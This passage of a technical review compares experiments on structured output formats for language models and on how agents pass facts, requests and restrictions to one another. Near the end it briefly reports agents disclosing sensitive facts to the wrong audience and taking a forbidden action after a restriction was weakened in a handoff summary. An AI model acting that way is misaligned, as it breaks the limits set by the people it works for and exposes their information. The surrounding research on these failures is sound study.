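| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
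| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The changes are in percentage points, averaged over the three tasks and the available formats. To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and switched constrained decoding on or off. For the open models, the request alone lowered performance by 3.9 points on average and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6, so about 70% of the loss came from the prompt. In 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format they compared, at least one of the two steps had a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those 39 the request alone was enough to produce it.

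Enforcement still raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, so they also gave credit for a correct answer inside an invalid output. A typed channel would reject that output, and the agent would have to try again. The loss of 1.6 points may be worthwhile for a developer who needs valid messages from an open model.

Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average when asked to use a format. The exception was GPT-5 nano, the oldest. GPT-5.4 nano's large loss under constrained decoding came from the less common formats. On the mathematics problems, it lost 59 points in XML but gained 2 in JSON. Under the XML grammar, it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered JSON and did not carry over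 to other formats. The three closed models that lost nothing from a format request are all small or cheap versions, so handling such a request does not require a maker's largest model.

The models in Lee and colleagues' data seem to have lost accuracy mainly because the request for a structured format changed how much they reasoned. Correct answers turned wrong most often where the format made the output much shorter or much longer, and least often where the length hardly changed. *ToolScan* (2024), a benchmark of function calling, suggests instead that the extra spaces, colons and indentation of structured formats use up tokens that the model needs for the task. But in Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of structured answers were shorter than the same model's free answers, with a median difference of 162 tokens.

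A format that leaves no room for reasoning should, in theory, hurt performance, because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and a short answer gives it only a few steps. *CRANE*, by Banerjee and colleagues (2025), which Lee and colleagues cite, proves that if the grammar allows only a finite set of outputs and no reasoning text, the model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. CRANE's remedy is to add grammar rules that let the model reason in free text before the constrained part. The proof does not cover schemas with an open reasoning field, which Lee and colleagues mostly tested, so the losses in their table need some other explanation.

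### Schema size and room to reason

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) proposes that a format hurts performance only when a model has little capacity to spare. The main experiment used 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics set, which Fan calls MATH-Hard. In one prompt, Fan asked the model in a single short sentence to think step by step. In another, 1,774 characters long, Fan asked for a nested JSON object with fields for understanding the problem, known values, approach, verified steps and final answer.

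The long prompt might make the model do worse because of its length or the extra analysis it required, so Fan added a control that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
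| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 36.2 points in total, 8.0 from the detailed instructions and 28.2 from the JSON. GPT-4o-mini lost 8.6 points from the instructions and 19.4 from the JSON. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute each model's entire loss to the format.

Most of Haiku's loss came from answers that were cut off. Every answer had a limit of 2,048 tokens, and in JSON Haiku hit that limit on 49 of the 100 problems and got 45 of those wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's JSON score rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, so the cutoff accounted for 31.5 of the 36.2 points lost, or 87%. The new score was 4.7 points below the short prompt's, but above the 80.7% that Haiku reached with detailed prose under the old limit. These results provide little evidence that JSON harmed Haiku's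 reasoning once it had room to finish.

Fan suggests that keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks competes with the mathematics. GPT-4o-mini's results are the better evidence for this, because the model never hit the limit and quadrupling it raised the JSON score only from 34% to 36%. The experiment doesn't observe that competition directly, and other explanations are possible, such as the fields pushing the model into a worse method.

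Fan also varied the size of the schema.

| Model | Free text | Answer field only | One reasoning field | Structured steps | Full nested schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

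With one reasoning field next to the answer, no model lost more than a point. This is the paper's most practical result, because messages between agents seldom need the full nested schema. In the answer-only column, GPT-4o fell to 17% because the schema gave it nowhere to reason and it answered immediately. The rows don't isolate one cause, because the larger schemas also had longer prompts, more fields and deeper nesting.

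Forced function calling lowered accuracy even more. On the same problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text, 51% in JSON mode, 34% with the full schema in the prompt and 10% when it had to call a tool. When forced to call the tool, it usually wrote only the arguments, without reasoning first. When it could choose whether to call the tool, it did so in 8 of 100 cases and scored 57%. Calling a tool did little harm when the model could reason first. GPT-4o, given the same choice, wrote its reasoning and called the tool in the same response in 70 cases, and also scored 57%.

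GPT-4o-mini solved fewer problems in JSON mode than in free text, but it used fewer output tokens per correct answer. It typically wrote 436 tokens in JSON mode and 752 in free text, or roughly 855 and 1,250 per correct answer. Forced function calling produced the shortest outputs, at 328 tokens, but needed about 3,300 per correct answer.

The evidence that fixed formats harm the strongest models is weak. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.09). Its accuracy also fell by 4.0 points on GPQA Diamond, which isn't significant either, and by 0.2 points on 500 much harder problems. Pooling AIME and GPQA gives *p* = 0.024, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the results,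 and adding the third set raises *p* to 0.17.

The paper has a single author, and nearly all its main results come from the same 100 problems. With 100 problems, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, although comparing scores on the same problems is more precise. The drops of 20 or 30 points are too large to be sampling error.

A more serious problem is that Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, instead of 93%, when Fan later repeated the test with the full schema. Its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's servers and keeps the original number. But a server change that harms only the answers with a heavy schema is itself a kind of format penalty, at least for a developer who uses that server. The claim that Sonnet handles the full schema without loss is therefore much less secure than it appears from the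 average of 88.7%.

### A causal analysis that found almost no effect

By contrast, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios with GPT-4o. They compared plain text with JSON, XML and YAML on eight datasets, including school mathematics, credit decisions and code. In every format the model had to give its reasoning before its answer, and they converted one template into the others so that the instructions matched. They also varied the persona in the prompt, tested each version separately and combined the results.

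The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight datasets times three formats), each judged at two significance thresholds. Two of the 24 showed an effect at the 5% threshold, and three did at 10%. If formats made no difference, chance would produce about 1.2 at 5% and 2.4 at 10%. The effects also went in different directions. JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%.

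A lack of statistical significance doesn't prove there was no effect. On OpsEval, a benchmark about running computer systems, JSON raised the score from 25% to 33%, and even this difference was not statistically significant. But most of the other differences were under two points, so a general penalty as large as the one Fan found for GPT-4o would have been visible.

Schema size probably explains most of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues asked for two fields, and when Fan gave GPT-4o a schema of about that size, it did no worse than in free text (58.7% against 56.3%). It lost 12 to 14 points only with the full nested schema.

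Fan favors task difficulty as the explanation. On GSM8K, even the full schema changed no model's JSON score by more than four points, and GPT-4o scored above 94% on several of Yuan and colleagues' datasets. But difficulty can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o scored only 48% on Yuan and colleagues' questions about the causes of credit decisions, and no format lowered that score. The length of the derivation may matter more than difficulty, since a format that shortens the reasoning does more damage when the answer depends on many steps.

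The loss also depends on the model. Lee and colleagues found losses in open models with equally simple schemas. Yuan and colleagues found that o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was less sensitive to formats than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) asked models to draw a causal graph before they corrected their own mistakes. With this step, the share of mistakes corrected fell from 96.6% to 84.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo but rose from 95.2% to 97.1% for GPT-5.2. A fixed format doesn't always hurt weak models, though. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), a prompt that set out a chain of causes helped a model with 4 billion parameters only when the model also had to use a fixed output format.

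The experiments suggest that a short schema with room for reasoning lowers a recent closed model's score little, if at all, and a small open model's score by a few points. Large losses occur when the schema is long and the model is near its limits, when the output breaks off, or when the format leaves no room for reasoning.

### Newer models and the choice of answer

None of these accuracy tests used the models that came out in the summer of 2026. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) included some of them, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but measured how varied their answers were. Parikh asked each model questions with no wrong answers, which were to name a tree, a colour or any word, first in plain chat and then in JSON.

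JSON made the answers more alike. When the models could pick any word, the share that chose "serendipity", the most common answer, rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The effect was smaller across all 31 questions. Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were given the other models' answers, and the average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when considered individually, all towards the common answer. Some preferences changed completely. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in chat, but did so every time in JSON.

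As in the accuracy experiments, the request for JSON was responsible rather than the decoder, since enforcing the schema changed the average by only another 0.03 bits. Developers sometimes combine different models because they make different mistakes, and Liu and colleagues calculated that voting helps less when errors coincide. If JSON also makes models' wrong answers more alike, a typed channel could weaken a team's vote even though no single agent became less accurate, and accuracy tests on one model can't detect this. Parikh did not test this possibility, and similarity in naming trees may not carry over to mistakes in mathematics.

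### Delayed formatting

If the harm comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, a developer can separate the two. In delayed formatting, the model first receives the task without the schema and solves it in ordinary text. It then receives its own solution and the schema, and copies the result into the fields. A program can use constrained decoding in this second step, after the model has settled on an answer. The program checks the finished record and sends only that record.

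In the example of the failing test, the agent would first write several paragraphs about the log, rule out the time-zone code and conclude that the fault is in parse_date(). It would then fill in {"function": "parse_date", "fault": "rejects two-digit years"}.

The simplest version uses two separate calls. Tam and colleagues tried this in 2024 and found that most models scored almost the same as in free text, though Llama 3 8B introduced a few errors in the conversion. Fan put both phases into one prompt, with a clear separator between them, and calculated the share of the loss that came back:

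recovery = (delayed − simultaneous) / (free text − simultaneous).

With the two-phase prompt, GPT-4o-mini recovered 87% of the accuracy it had lost to the fixed format, rising from 37.4% to 56.7% against 59.6% in free text. Haiku recovered about 80%, rising from 54.3% to 82.0% against 89.0% in free text, but it had done just as well when Fan raised the token limit instead. GPT-4o reached 58.3%, five points above its free-text score, probably because the two-phase prompt also gave it better instructions.

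Lee and colleagues tested separate calls on their six open models. Using two calls instead of formatting in a single pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and reduced it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. They also tried a model's built-in thinking mode, in which it writes hidden reasoning before the visible answer. Thinking mode produced a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but significantly reduced accuracy in 11 combinations, most of them involving logic puzzles.

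On GPQA, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3.1 32B scored seven or eight points higher with two calls than in free text. Copying an answer into a schema shouldn't make it more accurate, but the second call may have let the model correct itself or made the answer easier for the scoring program to find. Part of the recovery may therefore have nothing to do with formatting.

Delayed formatting also helped less with writing. Lee and colleagues asked five models to write texts in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. When the models wrote without thinking mode, the LaTeX requirement lowered another model's ratings of the texts' quality by 5 to 16 points, even when the rating model saw the text with the markup removed. Using two calls recovered part of this loss, but thinking mode recovered none of it. A required format may therefore harm an agent's message more when the message is a long draft than when it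 is a number or a function name.

Using more tokens can thus avoid most of the accuracy loss caused by the format, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how many times agents read the message. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, reads them again in a second call and writes a record of 200 tokens. Leaving aside the instructions, that uses 1,200 more tokens than sending the reasoning directly. Each later reading of the record saves 800 tokens, so if tokens read and written count equally, the second call reduces the total once agents have read the message twice. That happens almost immediately in a group chat that resends the whole history every turn, but never when two agents exchange only one message.

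A single call is cheaper if the interface lets the agent write text before its tool call. Haiku scored 88% on MATH-Hard this way, about the same as in free text. The program can then forward only the tool's arguments, much as PACT publishes a short record and withholds the reasoning. The schema must still have a field for what the receiver needs, such as the connector type in the earlier example.

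## Experiments on passing facts and requests between agents

Even a correct message may have to go through other agents before it reaches the one that needs it. It is hard to tell from an ordinary team task how well agents pass messages on, because a team that fails may have lost the message, misread it or been unable to solve the problem anyway. Two experiments from 2026 remove nearly all of the problem solving. In one, agents in a line copy a list of facts from one to the next. In the other, they carry requests across a network to the only agent that can answer them.

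### Copying twelve facts

The copying experiment, from July 2026, resembles the game of telephone. It starts with a brief of twelve facts. A brief about a software release, for example, includes the ticket's owner, the deadline, the old and new port numbers, the budget, which migration has to run first, and a ban on rolling back the schema. The first agent rewrites the brief in a set format, the second rewrites the first agent's message, and so on for six rewrites, or hops. Every agent is told to pass on everything. A grader model that sees only the latest message then answers one question about each fact, and recall is the share of questions it answers correctly.

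The experimenters compared five message formats: ordinary prose, prose with an added instruction to be precise, JSON, triples (such as "ticket, owner, Felix Okafor") and key-value lines. When a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, relayed the messages, recall after six hops was at least 0.973 in every format. Most of the small loss occurred in the first rewrite. Giving the agents extra work at each hop raised the cost by 24 to 53% but changed recall by no more than 1.8 points.

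When the relay works this well, the choice of format affects little except the number of tokens billed. Precise prose matched JSON's recall with 26% fewer tokens per message. It used about 63% fewer billed output tokens, because the model wrote an average of 574 hidden reasoning tokens per hop when it had to produce JSON and only 139 for precise prose.

The format mattered much more with a weak relay, a quantized Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After six hops, the best and worst formats were 20.5 points apart, compared with 2.3 points for the strong relay on the same 50 briefs.

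The weak relay lost facts both when an agent first put the brief into the required format (encoding loss) and in later copies (drift). JSON had high encoding loss and little drift. Its recall was 0.800 after the first hop, about 16 points below precise prose, but it fell only 4.7 points over the next five hops, compared with 21.8 points for ordinary prose.

The experimenters also searched each message for the text of every fact, which needs no grader. The results for the weak relay show the same pattern.

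| Format | Facts found after hop 1 | Facts found after hop 6 | Points lost between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

Ordinary prose does better than JSON at first but much worse by the end, so a test with a single handoff would have favored the wrong format for a long chain. On this measure, JSON's encoding loss relative to precise prose is about 10 points rather than 16. Some of the difference may be because the weak model's JSON was harder for the grader to read.

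Precise prose was still ahead on both measures after six hops. Its lead over JSON in recall was 6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 13.0, so the two may be equally good at that distance. If each format kept losing facts at its own rate, JSON would overtake precise prose at around the ninth or tenth hop, but nobody tested a chain that long. The experimenters suggest that a strong model could write the JSON once and weak models could pass it along, but they did not test this.

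One added instruction therefore did most of what a schema is supposed to do.

### Errors that survive in every format

A channel that preserves facts also preserves mistakes. The experimenters replaced one name with a wrong one in messages from the weak relay after the third hop, for example changing the ticket's owner from Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov. They then passed the original and altered messages on separately for three more hops.

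The wrong name survived all three hops in 83% of chains with key-value lines, 97% with JSON and 100% with precise prose. Key-value lines were also the most likely to lose facts in general, so their lower rate is not evidence of useful error correction. Correct names survived at similar rates, between 86% and 100%.

The other eleven facts showed no detectable loss in any format. The data rule out an average loss of more than about 13 points for ordinary prose and any average loss for JSON, though each format had only 28 to 37 chains.

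A typed schema can't catch this kind of error, because "Hassan Petrov" is as valid a value for an owner field as "Felix Okafor". No agent in the chain could have caught it either, since nothing else in the brief depended on the name. If the brief had also listed the owner's team or email address, a careful reader might have noticed a contradiction, and some formats might have made it easier to spot. The experiment didn't test that case.

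### Sending requests across a network

Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026), in *CypherMAS*, tested whether agents can send a request to the right agent and get the answer back. Each of 25 agents holds an encrypted message and a decoder for another agent's message. Each agent knows which agent has the decoder for its own message but can write only to its direct neighbours. The message therefore has to travel through other agents, and the decrypted text has to return the same way. All 25 agents do this at once while forwarding and decrypting messages for one another. They can see the whole network, and a tool does the decryption, so the task requires almost no reasoning about content.

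Suppose Bob has to reach Carol through Alice. In the typed mode, he fills in fields for the message type (forward), the encrypted text, its owner (Bob) and its target (Carol). In the free-text mode, he writes Alice a few sentences asking her to pass the text to Carol for decryption and send him the result.

Kostromin and colleagues arranged the agents in a chain, a ring, a star or a bipartite graph, in which agents form two groups and write only to the other group. They placed the decoders as far from their users as possible. In a ring of 25 agents, this distance is 12 steps, so the agents need at least 25 × 12 × 2 = 600 messages. The minimum for the chain is 624. In the star and the bipartite graph, no decoder is more than two steps away, so the minimums are only 96 and 100.

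The experiments used eleven open-weight models with 4 to 753 billion parameters. The table gives the share of agents that recovered their message, with the typed mode first and free text second.

| Model | Chain | Ring | Star | Bipartite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.48 | 0.04 → 0.33 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
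| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.55 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 0.83 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Averaged over the four networks, free text raised success for seven of the eleven models and lowered it for the other four. Two of those four, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, rarely succeeded in either mode. They could not send several messages in one turn, so an agent that received two requests handled one and dropped the other. Of the five models that averaged above 0.7 in the typed mode, three did better in free text and two did worse.

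Each figure in the table averages only three runs, and some of the standard deviations are large. Gemma's drop from 1.00 to 0.83 on the bipartite graph has a standard deviation of 0.30. All 25 agents succeeded in two of its three free-text runs, so the whole drop comes from the third, in which the average implies that only about 12 succeeded.

Qwen3.8-27B's rise from 0.55 to 0.96 on the chain is much harder to attribute to chance, since the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.04. In the typed mode, 36% of its agents failed because the decrypted text was lost on the way back, and 7% failed because their request never reached the decoder. With free text, an agent can ask everyone along the route to return the result. The typed response has fields for the owner and the decrypted text but none for the route, so each agent has to work out where to send it next. This might explain the difference,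 but Kostromin and colleagues could classify errors automatically only in the typed mode, so there is no matching count for free text. The two modes also had different prompts, and the typed one had to explain five kinds of message and their fields.

Kostromin and colleagues repeated the test with ten runs for four of the models. Qwen3.6-27B again scored lower in free text on the star (0.78 against 0.97) and the ring (0.44 against 0.62). For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the star, free text was ahead with three runs (0.39 against 0.27) but behind with ten (0.27 against 0.36). Three of the free-text results from the ten-run test are identical to those from the three-run test, including the standard deviations, so the repeat may cover fewer cases than it appears to.

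A stricter measure is how often all 25 agents succeed in the same run, which matters if a team needs every part of its work. In the typed mode, only GLM-5.2 achieved this on the chain or the ring, in one of three runs on each. In free text, it did so in all three runs on the ring but in none on the chain, though its average success on the chain was 0.96.

### Messages and money

Like the success rate, the number of messages did not change consistently between the two modes. On the chain, Qwen3.6-27B sent an average of 549 messages in the typed mode and 1,156 in free text, with almost the same success rate. Kostromin and colleagues attribute the increase to wordy requests that led agents to ask for confirmation again. GLM-5.2 sent more messages in the typed mode (1,248) than in free text (573), because 45% of its typed messages on the chain were duplicates. But on the bipartite graph it sent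 100 messages in the typed mode and 246 in free text.

These averages also depend heavily on individual runs that got stuck in loops. GLM-5.2's figure of 1,248 has a standard deviation of 719, and its average over ten runs was 803.

Sending fewer messages doesn't always make a run cheaper, because an agent rereads its history at every turn. On the ring, DeepSeek-V4-Flash sent more messages in free text than in the typed mode (691 against 600), but at list prices a run cost $0.27 in free text and $0.45 in the typed mode. For Qwen3.6-27B on the chain, a run cost $12.67 in free text and $2.90 in the typed mode. About nine of the 25 agents succeeded in either mode, so the cost per successful agent was roughly $1.37 in free text and $0.32 in the typed mode.

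### Why a capable model can copy well and still misroute

Both experiments tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash. As a relay, it kept 99.7% of the facts through six hops of JSON. In the locked-box task on the ring, 69% of its agents succeeded with typed messages, compared with 99% in free text. The typed runs varied a good deal (standard deviation 0.21), and the two experiments used different sampling settings, but a model that copies JSON almost perfectly can evidently still have trouble with a typed protocol.

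Copying a message is easier than routing requests through a network. A relay agent receives one message and only has to pass it on intact to one recipient. An agent in the network has to keep track of whose request it holds, whether the text is travelling out or back, which neighbour comes next and which other requests are still waiting. Its mistakes are also more serious. A relay that drops one of twelve facts still delivers the other eleven, but an agent that sends a request the wrong way may lose it completely.

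Small error rates add up over a long route. On the chain, each request needs about 25 transmissions, counting both directions. If every transmission failed independently with the same probability, Qwen3.8-27B's typed score of 0.55 would correspond to a failure rate of 2.4% per transmission, and its free-text score of 0.96 to less than 0.2%. On the star, where a request needs only about four transmissions, the same 2.4% would give a score of about 0.91, but the model scored 1.00. Longer routes therefore seem to make each transmission less reliable, as well as adding more transmissions.

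Model capability matters in both tests. In the copying test, it determines whether format has much effect, although that conclusion rests on one strong and one weak model, which also differed in maker, numerical precision and server. In the network test, the smallest models failed on long routes in both modes, while the largest, GLM-5.2, scored at least 0.91 everywhere in both. Between these extremes, capability does not predict which mode will work better. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have the same maker and parameter count, but free text lowered the older model's average score and raised the newer one's.

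### Open-ended work

In both experiments, the agents receive finished information and instructions for using it. In practice, an agent often has to decide what is worth passing on, which is why the ability to ask a question helped so much in Chu and Shen's lookup task. The choice becomes harder when the message has to be short. For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which sensitive information came with restrictions on its use, such as a note that it was for the scheduler only. They had models summarize each scenario for the next agent and scored how well the summaries preserved the facts and the restrictions, from 0 to 1.

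| Model | Facts, 25-word limit | Restrictions, baseline | Restrictions, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.690 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.557 |

The copying experiment also included a restriction, a ban on schema rollbacks, but its agents were told to keep everything. A high recall score therefore doesn't show that agents would keep the ban if they had to choose what to keep. Wang and colleagues also tried typed fields listing who was allowed to see each fact. With correct lists, neither of their two main models disclosed anything to the wrong audience in 48 tests. With reversed lists, GPT-5-mini disclosed facts to the wrong audience in 44 of 48 tests and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 38, so the format passed on errors here as it had with the wrong owner's name.

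A restriction can also stop working even though it remains in the message. In one condition of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), the summary left the next agent responsible for an unresolved approval. The restriction stopped working in 34% of 120 cases, and the agent took the forbidden action in 31%.

The harder problem is that an agent may not yet know what it needs to say. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The rules fit within that limit. With a note that stated them, a small DeepSeek model reached the goal in 96% of rounds, compared with 0.6% without a note. Yet all six models learned less when passing notes along the chain than when one agent played all eight rounds with full memory. In the last four rounds,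 GPT-6 Astra reached the goal 65% of the time in the chain and 82% with full memory.

Liu traced most of the loss to agents writing each note from the previous note. The results are clearest in the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, which were scored on a scale of 0 to 5. The ordinary chain scored 1.65. When the writer of each note could also read the records of all earlier rounds, the score rose to 3.47 with the same 300-character limit. One agent with full memory scored 4.24. Laying out the note as a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help, and scored 1.57.

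A writer can easily leave out an observation that makes sense only alongside a later one, because the writer doesn't yet know it matters. The copying experiment can't detect this loss, since an agent can copy a port number without understanding what it is for. Liu's games are artificial too, and the ten-game results come from the cases with the largest losses, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real projects.

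In other respects, the controlled tests may make a lost message look worse than it would in practice. A relay agent that receives eleven facts has no way to find the twelfth, but a coding agent can look in the code, so some of the harm from a poor message is extra work rather than failure. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and let other agents take over. Those that received only the code repository often had to rediscover what the previous agent had learned, which took substantially more steps and tokens. According to Liu's summary of that work, handoff notes had a smaller effect on the number of tasks solved than on this extra work, and the effect on tasks solved depended on the model.

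In the 1,620 experiments of *Silo-Bench* (2026), each agent held part of the information. The agents actively exchanged it and organized themselves in ways that suited the task, but they consistently failed to combine what they received into a correct answer.

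## Benchmark tests of whole teams under different message formats

In a benchmark test of a whole team, researchers give the agents questions or programming tasks with known answers, then run the test again with different rules for their messages. The agents have to both decide what to send and solve the problem, so the final score measures the message format's combined effect on these steps but can't show which one went wrong.

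### Agents that choose their own format

In one of the first such tests, *Beyond Natural Language*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) split the evidence for each question between two agents, who took turns writing to each other until they agreed on an answer. The researchers prompted agents in the control condition to share and discuss what they knew, and agents in the other condition, AutoForm, to avoid natural language and choose a clearer format, such as JSON, XML or code.

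The test used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. HotpotQA and WikiHop questions require facts from several passages. NarrativeQA questions are about a whole book, and each agent read half of it. The score is F1, which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the words of the team's answer match those of the correct answer. On HotpotQA, the result depended on which model spoke first.

| First speaker | Second speaker | F1, prose | F1, AutoForm | Tokens, prose | Tokens, AutoForm |
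|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 345.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 145.2 | 115.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 333.9 | 102.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 499.7 | 236.1 |

The paper's headline saving of up to 72.7% of tokens comes from the first row alone. Across all three benchmarks, AutoForm raised the score in five of the six comparisons where GPT-4 spoke first and left it unchanged in the other. Where GPT-3.5 spoke first, the score fell in five of six. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often wrote messages that were too short to be useful or made up an answer. With only 100 questions, any single gap in the table could be due to chance, but whether the score rose or fell closely matched which model spoke first.

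GPT-4's own format looked a little like the agent languages of the 1990s. One agent that needed a film director's nationality wrote "@Fiona: ContextCheck: Darren Benjamin Shepherd nationality?", which names a recipient, a type of message and its content. Chen and colleagues therefore tried making two GPT-4 agents use a format based on KQML, one of those older languages. On HotpotQA this format scored 0.74, better than prose, but used 313.8 tokens, more than twice as many. On NarrativeQA it scored only 0.27, and a JSON version scored 0.21, while prose and AutoForm both scored 0.43. Chen and colleagues do not explain the drop.

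AutoForm's savings may have little to do with abandoning prose, because its prompt also emphasized clarity and brevity and the control prompt didn't. In the copying experiment, an instruction to be precise provided most of the benefit of a schema. A request for brief prose might similarly have produced most of AutoForm's savings.

JSON syntax on its own saves few tokens. *LDP* (2026) compared three ways of handing a task to another agent. Raw text took 1,215 tokens, and the same text in A2A's JSON format took 1,128. A message with typed fields for the task type, instruction and expected output took 765, because the fields replaced wordy phrasing that the A2A version kept. Quality ratings did not differ detectably between typed fields (5.70) and raw text (5.54; *p* = 0.96).

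### Why no simple message policy works everywhere

Huang and colleagues arrived at PACT after testing the five simpler policies on two kinds of team. In the split-evidence team, two agents each receive five paragraphs, only one of which is useful, and must combine the two useful ones. For example, one agent has a paragraph about *Arthur's Magazine*, the other has one about *First for Women*, and the question is which magazine started first. In the pipeline team, a planner writes a plan, a critic reviews it, a refiner revises it and a solver gives the answer.

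Both teams ran on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The paper gives the scores for the five policies only in a chart, but describes the chart clearly enough to compare the policies.

| What the agent passes on | Split-evidence team | Pipeline team |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, including reasoning | Expensive and not the best | Most expensive at every model size, and well behind the best |
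| Concise version, written with reasoning switched off | Good | Weak |
| Conclusion only | Much weaker | Fairly good |
| Brief summary | Good in some runs with the 8B model, worse with larger ones | Good in some runs with the 8B model, worse with larger ones |
| Artifact only | Often the best score, but about three times the tokens | Competitive with larger models, weaker with the 8B model |

When the evidence is split between two agents, sending only the conclusion fails because neither agent can reach one alone. The agent with the paragraph about *Arthur's Magazine* can't say which magazine is older, and its partner needs the date, 1844. The connector example had the same problem, since each agent could truthfully report only a 50% chance of a match. In a pipeline, the roles run in a fixed order, so the purpose of a revised plan is already clear to the solver and the plan alone is often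 enough.

Switching off reasoning has nearly the opposite effect. A planner or critic needs to think for longer than an agent that only has to find a date in a paragraph. The concise version therefore hurts the pipeline in two ways: it makes the sender's work worse, and it shortens the message.

PACT's three fields are meant to supply what the simple policies leave out. ACTION contains what the sender has done or what the receiver should do next, STATE contains the evidence, and RESULT contains the outcome. In the magazine example, the first agent asks for the founding year of *First for Women* in ACTION, quotes the sentence about *Arthur's Magazine* in STATE, and reports in RESULT that *Arthur's Magazine* dates from 1844. The format thus has a set place for questions, which were very valuable in Chu and Shen's lookup task.

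### PACT against other teams

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues compared PACT with three designs that use prose. The free-prose team keeps every message in the shared history. In Chain of Agents, each agent reads only the message just before its own. In debate, four agents revise their answers over three rounds and then vote. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The pipeline score is the average accuracy on GPQA Diamond, OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and two years of the AIME mathematics competition.

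| Design | HotpotQA F1, split evidence | Tokens per problem | Pipeline tasks, average | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 50.1 | 8,857 | 68.0% | 32,762 |
| Chain of Agents | 54.2 | 5,871 | 71.8% | 21,939 |
| Debate | 60.3 | 12,258 | 73.6% | 99,676 |
| PACT | 61.5 | 4,821 | 73.7% | 19,083 |

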